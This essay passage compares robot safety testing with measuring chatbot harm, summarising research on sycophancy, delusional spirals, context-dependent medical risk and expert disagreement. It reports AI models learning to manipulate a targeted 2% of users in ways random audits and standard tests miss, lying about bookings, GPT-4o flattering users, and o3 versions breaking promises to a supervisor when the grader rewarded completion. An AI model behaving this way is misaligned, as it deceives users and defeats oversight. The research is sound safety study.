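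The simulation made all these users reward bad behaviour, which is unrealistic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the second setting with only 2% of users doing so. The model learned to recognize these users from hints about their character and behaved well with everyone else. If a model harms only that 2%, an inspector who reads 100 random conversations has a 13% chance ($0.98^{100}$) of seeing nothing wrong. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity did not distinguish the trained model from the original.

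Using an outside judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data had mixed results. The model stopped lying about bookings but began talking users out of them, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harmful encouragement, though it improved the model's scores on the public tests.

Later evidence comes closer to real use. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that a simulated audience would prefer. Harmful content became more common in nine of ten combinations of model and type of harm. Real people also preferred one trained model's pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons. Training had only slightly raised the share of that model's pitches that misdescribed the product, from 2.28%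 to 2.60%, and had made its social media posts more truthful.

In April 2025, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards for an update of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but users in a small trial liked the model, so OpenAI released it, then began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI believes the ratings weakened the main reward that had limited flattery, but it had made several changes at once, so the ratings may be only part of the cause.

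User ratings miss some harms more than others. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations with Claude that could leave people with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions that did not reflect their own values. Users rated these conversations above average, even when they showed signs of having adopted a false belief. But when they had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had written and regretting it, their ratings were far below average. A thumbs-down can therefore reveal a harm that the user regrets, but is unlikely to reveal a false belief that the user still holds.

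A model trained on human preferences won't necessarily learn to mislead people. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that Anthropic uses to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Choosing the answers it scored highest didn't change the rate of disempowering replies much.

A model can also learn to follow its grader, the automated process that scores its work in training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied this at Apollo Research and OpenAI, using versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then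 had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its coding task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader wanted the task done | Broke its promise when the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. In tests with harmless coding habits, such as using single or double quotation marks, the increase was clear on two of the four main task sets and uncertain on the other two.

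These models followed the grader without corrupting it, but following it is enough to make an unreliable harm signal dangerous. An honest model and one that only follows the grader behave alike as long as the grader rewards honesty. When the grader makes a mistake, only the second model repeats it, even if that model has learned that its developers want something else.

One possible remedy is to use a different signal. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) traces flattery to the preferences people express rather than to errors in learning them, and gives this as a reason for supervision by explicit rules or other models. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This would help with advice that pleases people at first and disappoints them later. It could also reward an agent for changing people slowly, and Williams and colleagues expect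 manipulation to become more effective as training methods get better at handling longer conversations.

A better check would use evidence the agent has had little chance to influence, such as bank records, reports from relatives, or a comparison with people who did not use the chatbot. Developers would have to keep this evidence out of the reward, or the agent might learn to influence it too.

### Do small changes have small effects?

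If a hand can take 100 newtons without pain, 101 newtons won't break a finger. SafeOpt, an algorithm that enlarges a safe region step by step, relies on this kind of smoothness.

Deleting one line from advice can cause serious harm. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) gives the example of a medical answer that recommends the diabetes drug empagliflozin and includes "sick day rules" for taking it during an illness. Without those rules, the answer still recommends the drug, but a patient who keeps taking it through a vomiting illness risks ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

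A single fact about the listener can matter just as much. Fasting is low-risk for most healthy adults but can be dangerous for someone with an ulcer. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had a language model score health and financial advice from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). The advice scored about 5 when the model had no information about the user. For highly vulnerable users, the score for the same advice fell to about 3 once the model was given their circumstances.

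Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, found the same problem in real use. They collected 15,555 health conversations from ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and had a language model judge the risk of each one with and without what the user had revealed in earlier chats. The model rated about one in five high-risk without that background. Adding it raised the high-risk share by 13 to 17 percentage points, and about a quarter of the conversations that had seemed safe were judged unsafe for that user.

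A quarter of the seemingly safe conversations is nearly 20% of all conversations, which is more than the net rise, so some conversations must have moved the other way. Either the advice suited those users better than it would suit most people, or the judge was inconsistent. Neither study had clinicians check the scores, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

SafeOpt would make little progress under these conditions. Suppose advice must score at least 4, a trial with one user scored 5, and changing one fact about the user can lower the score by 2. For the next user, who differs in one fact, the guaranteed score is

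$$5 - 2 \times 1 = 3 < 4.$$

SafeOpt would therefore refuse to give this advice to anybody who differs from the first user in even one fact.

The agent's own answers can also change abruptly, whereas a robot arm follows its planned path within a known error. In examples from *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), merely making a patient's message sound uncertain led models to recommend too much care in one case and too little in another, while most physicians gave the same advice as before. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) reports that 12 clinical models were about ten percentage points less accurate when the same cases were written in a patient's voice, though differences in how the researchers generated the two versions may explain part of the drop. A chatbot that passes a test on tidy case descriptions may therefore fail with patients.

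Plaut and colleagues' mentor algorithm addresses abrupt changes in harm by requiring smoothness only in *some* description of the situation, which need not be the wording of a message. In a description that gives enough weight to ulcers, two otherwise identical people are far apart if only one has an ulcer. The agent would then ask its mentor before giving both the same advice about fasting.

This answer is sound, but the person or system judging similarity must already know that ulcers matter for fasting. It also can't help with facts the agent doesn't have. Kempermann and colleagues added as many as five facts about the user to each question, including those that professionals considered most relevant, but this did not fully close the safety gap. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella are more hopeful, because in most of the harms they documented, the necessary information was already in the user's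 chat history. A safety check that reads the history could prevent many of these mistakes, with some loss of privacy.

### Does harm appear at once, in the person affected?

When a robot squeezes someone's hand too hard, the person feels it immediately, and an engineer can trace the pain to one movement. Dependence and delusions can build up over months. According to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), some users exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots over several months. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after one without it. The romance may have kept people talking, or people already absorbed in the conversations may have become romantic.

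A simple model shows why it isn't enough to check each conversation. Suppose each day's conversation adds an effect $a$, and a share $\rho$ of the accumulated effect remains the next day. After $n$ days the total is

$$D_n = a\,\frac{1-\rho^n}{1-\rho}.$$

Suppose two users each have one conversation a day, and each conversation adds harm $a$. If 90% of the first user's accumulated harm remains each day, the total never exceeds $10a$. If 99% of the second user's remains, the total approaches $100a$. With a limit of $20a$, the first user would never reach it, while the second would pass it on day 23, although no conversation was worse than the first.

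Workplace noise limits deal with this kind of accumulation by capping a worker's exposure over a day. An agent could likewise keep a running total of each user's exposure and become more reserved as the total rises. But nobody has measured $a$ or $\rho$ for emotional dependence, and the effect may not fade at a constant rate.

Slow harm at least leaves time for a warning. The users in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) had come to rely on chatbots well before they were in acute distress, for instance by turning to them over ordinary emotional discomfort. Reliance might therefore be a useful warning sign. To find out, researchers would also have to count the people who relied on a chatbot just as much but never became acutely distressed.

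The person harmed may not be in the conversation. Sharma and colleagues found that the most common subject of conversations that could distort a user's beliefs was what other people think or feel. In some, Claude labelled a user's partner narcissistic or abusive and told the user to leave. This may be good advice if the partner is abusive. If not, the partner bears much of the harm but can't correct the user's account or give the response a thumbs-down. El and Zou make a similar point about deceptive advertising and disinformation, which usually harm the public rather than whoever deployed the model.

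A robot's shield can protect everyone its sensors detect, but a chatbot learns about a user's partner only from the user. A developer could still forbid the chatbot from diagnosing people on the basis of one person's account. This would prevent some of the harm to them without anyone having to measure it.

Scale makes even very rare harms matter. If one conversation in a million does serious harm and a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, the result is

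$$\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 100{,}000{,}000 = 100$$

harmful conversations a day, or 36,500 a year. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in a million, a tester would need about three million conversations without a single harmful one.

The real rates may be much higher. Sharma and colleagues found a severe potential to distort someone's view of reality in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations, which would be 76,000 a day at the same volume. They found signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048%. A language model assigned these labels, and the researchers warn against treating them as precise. They think the second figure is probably too low, because people may never return to the chatbot to describe what happened.

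One advantage of an agent dealing with many people is that a developer who can recognize a harm will soon have many examples to study. But by then the agent will already have harmed those people, which the pain experiments were designed to avoid.

### Do people agree on what the harm is?

The pain volunteers already knew that pain was unpleasant, but mental health experts don't always agree on which reply would harm a patient. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies with the same scoring guide. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.40 is usually the minimum acceptable value. It was lowest for replies about suicide and self-harm.

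In interviews, the psychiatrists' reasoning sometimes put immediate safety first and sometimes stressed keeping the person engaged or taking their culture into account, which suggests that their disagreement wasn't simply due to carelessness. If one psychiatrist rates a reply 1 out of 5 and another rates it 5, the average of 3 represents neither view. Three people are too few to show how divided the whole profession is, but their disagreement shows that expert ratings aren't automatically a reliable signal of harm.

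More specific definitions may help. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), experienced clinicians who applied the same definitions of safe and unsafe behaviour agreed with one another, and an automated judge agreed with them. This shows that people can apply a definition consistently, though someone still has to choose it. For suicide risk, choosing one seems worthwhile even if some psychiatrists would have chosen differently.

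The line between persuasion and manipulation is harder to define. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes chatbot behaviour that manipulates people's beliefs, keeps them talking, or influences their decisions. It describes the last as language that subtly steers users towards particular choices. Taken literally, this would include a doctor who dwells on the benefits of giving up smoking. Someone who objects mainly to lies will accept the doctor's emphasis but reject an invented statistic, while someone who cares mainly about results may accept both if the patient stops smoking.

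Sharma and colleagues judge each conversation against the user's own values to avoid imposing one answer. They don't consider letting an AI decide harmful in itself, since people reasonably defer to parents and doctors. This approach respects people's differences, but transcripts rarely reveal someone's deeper values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm. The chatbot code from Huang and colleagues instead sets defaults that an informed adult may override, for example by asking for role-play. That works better for someone who knows what they are choosing than for someone who is already dependent and may say they are content.

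Researchers also dispute whether dependence is a harm or a way of coping. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) cites a study of adolescents in which earlier mental health problems predicted dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health later. A rule against all dependence might therefore take away a helpful way of coping.

Developers don't need to settle every dispute before they act. Hardly anyone would defend a chatbot that encourages suicide or lies about a booking, and developers can prohibit such behaviour without a theory of manipulation. Rules become harder to justify the closer they come to restricting warmth, emphasis and ordinary persuasion.

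### How tidy is robotics?

Robot engineers face milder versions of most of these problems. A robot arm that learns might get good readings by striking where it has no sensor. Harm from contact doesn't always change smoothly either, since a clamped hand tolerates far less energy from a sharp corner than from a blunt surface. Harm can also accumulate, and repeated pressing probably contributed to the bruises in the Mainz pain tests. Stopping, a fallback that language agents often lack, can also cause harm.

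Robots with a low failure rate can also have many failures in total if there are enough of them. Thumm and colleagues calculated 0.95 dangerous failures per million hours for their camera-based shield. At that rate, if all 5 million industrial robots worked near people for 2,000 hours a year, they would have about 9,500 dangerous failures a year.

Abrupt changes, accumulation and scale are therefore differences of degree, though sometimes enormous ones. An engineer can make a table of the shapes, body parts and kinds of contact that matter. No developer can list every fact that might turn good advice into bad advice, but developers can cover the common ones, such as illnesses, medicines and debts. Harm to absent people is also partly a matter of degree, since researchers could survey users' partners and families.

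A chatbot differs in kind from a robot because it can influence the people whose answers are used to measure its harm. An engineer who distrusts a robot's sensor can press the arm against a second gauge that wasn't used in training. But if a chatbot has changed what someone believes, that change may also affect their answers to a second questionnaire. Outside evidence helps when the harm leaves a trace, such as an empty bank account, but a false belief or a shift in values may leave none.

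Disagreements about what counts as harm also differ from those in robotics, at least for persuasion and dependence, because measurement can't settle them. The pain laboratories disagree about how much pressure hurts, which better sensors could resolve. Committees also have to choose how many people a limit should protect, but they can make that choice on a scale everyone understands. No such scale exists for deciding whether an evening spent with a chatbot comforted someone or deprived them of human company. An agent that talks to millions of people may also change how they answer that question.
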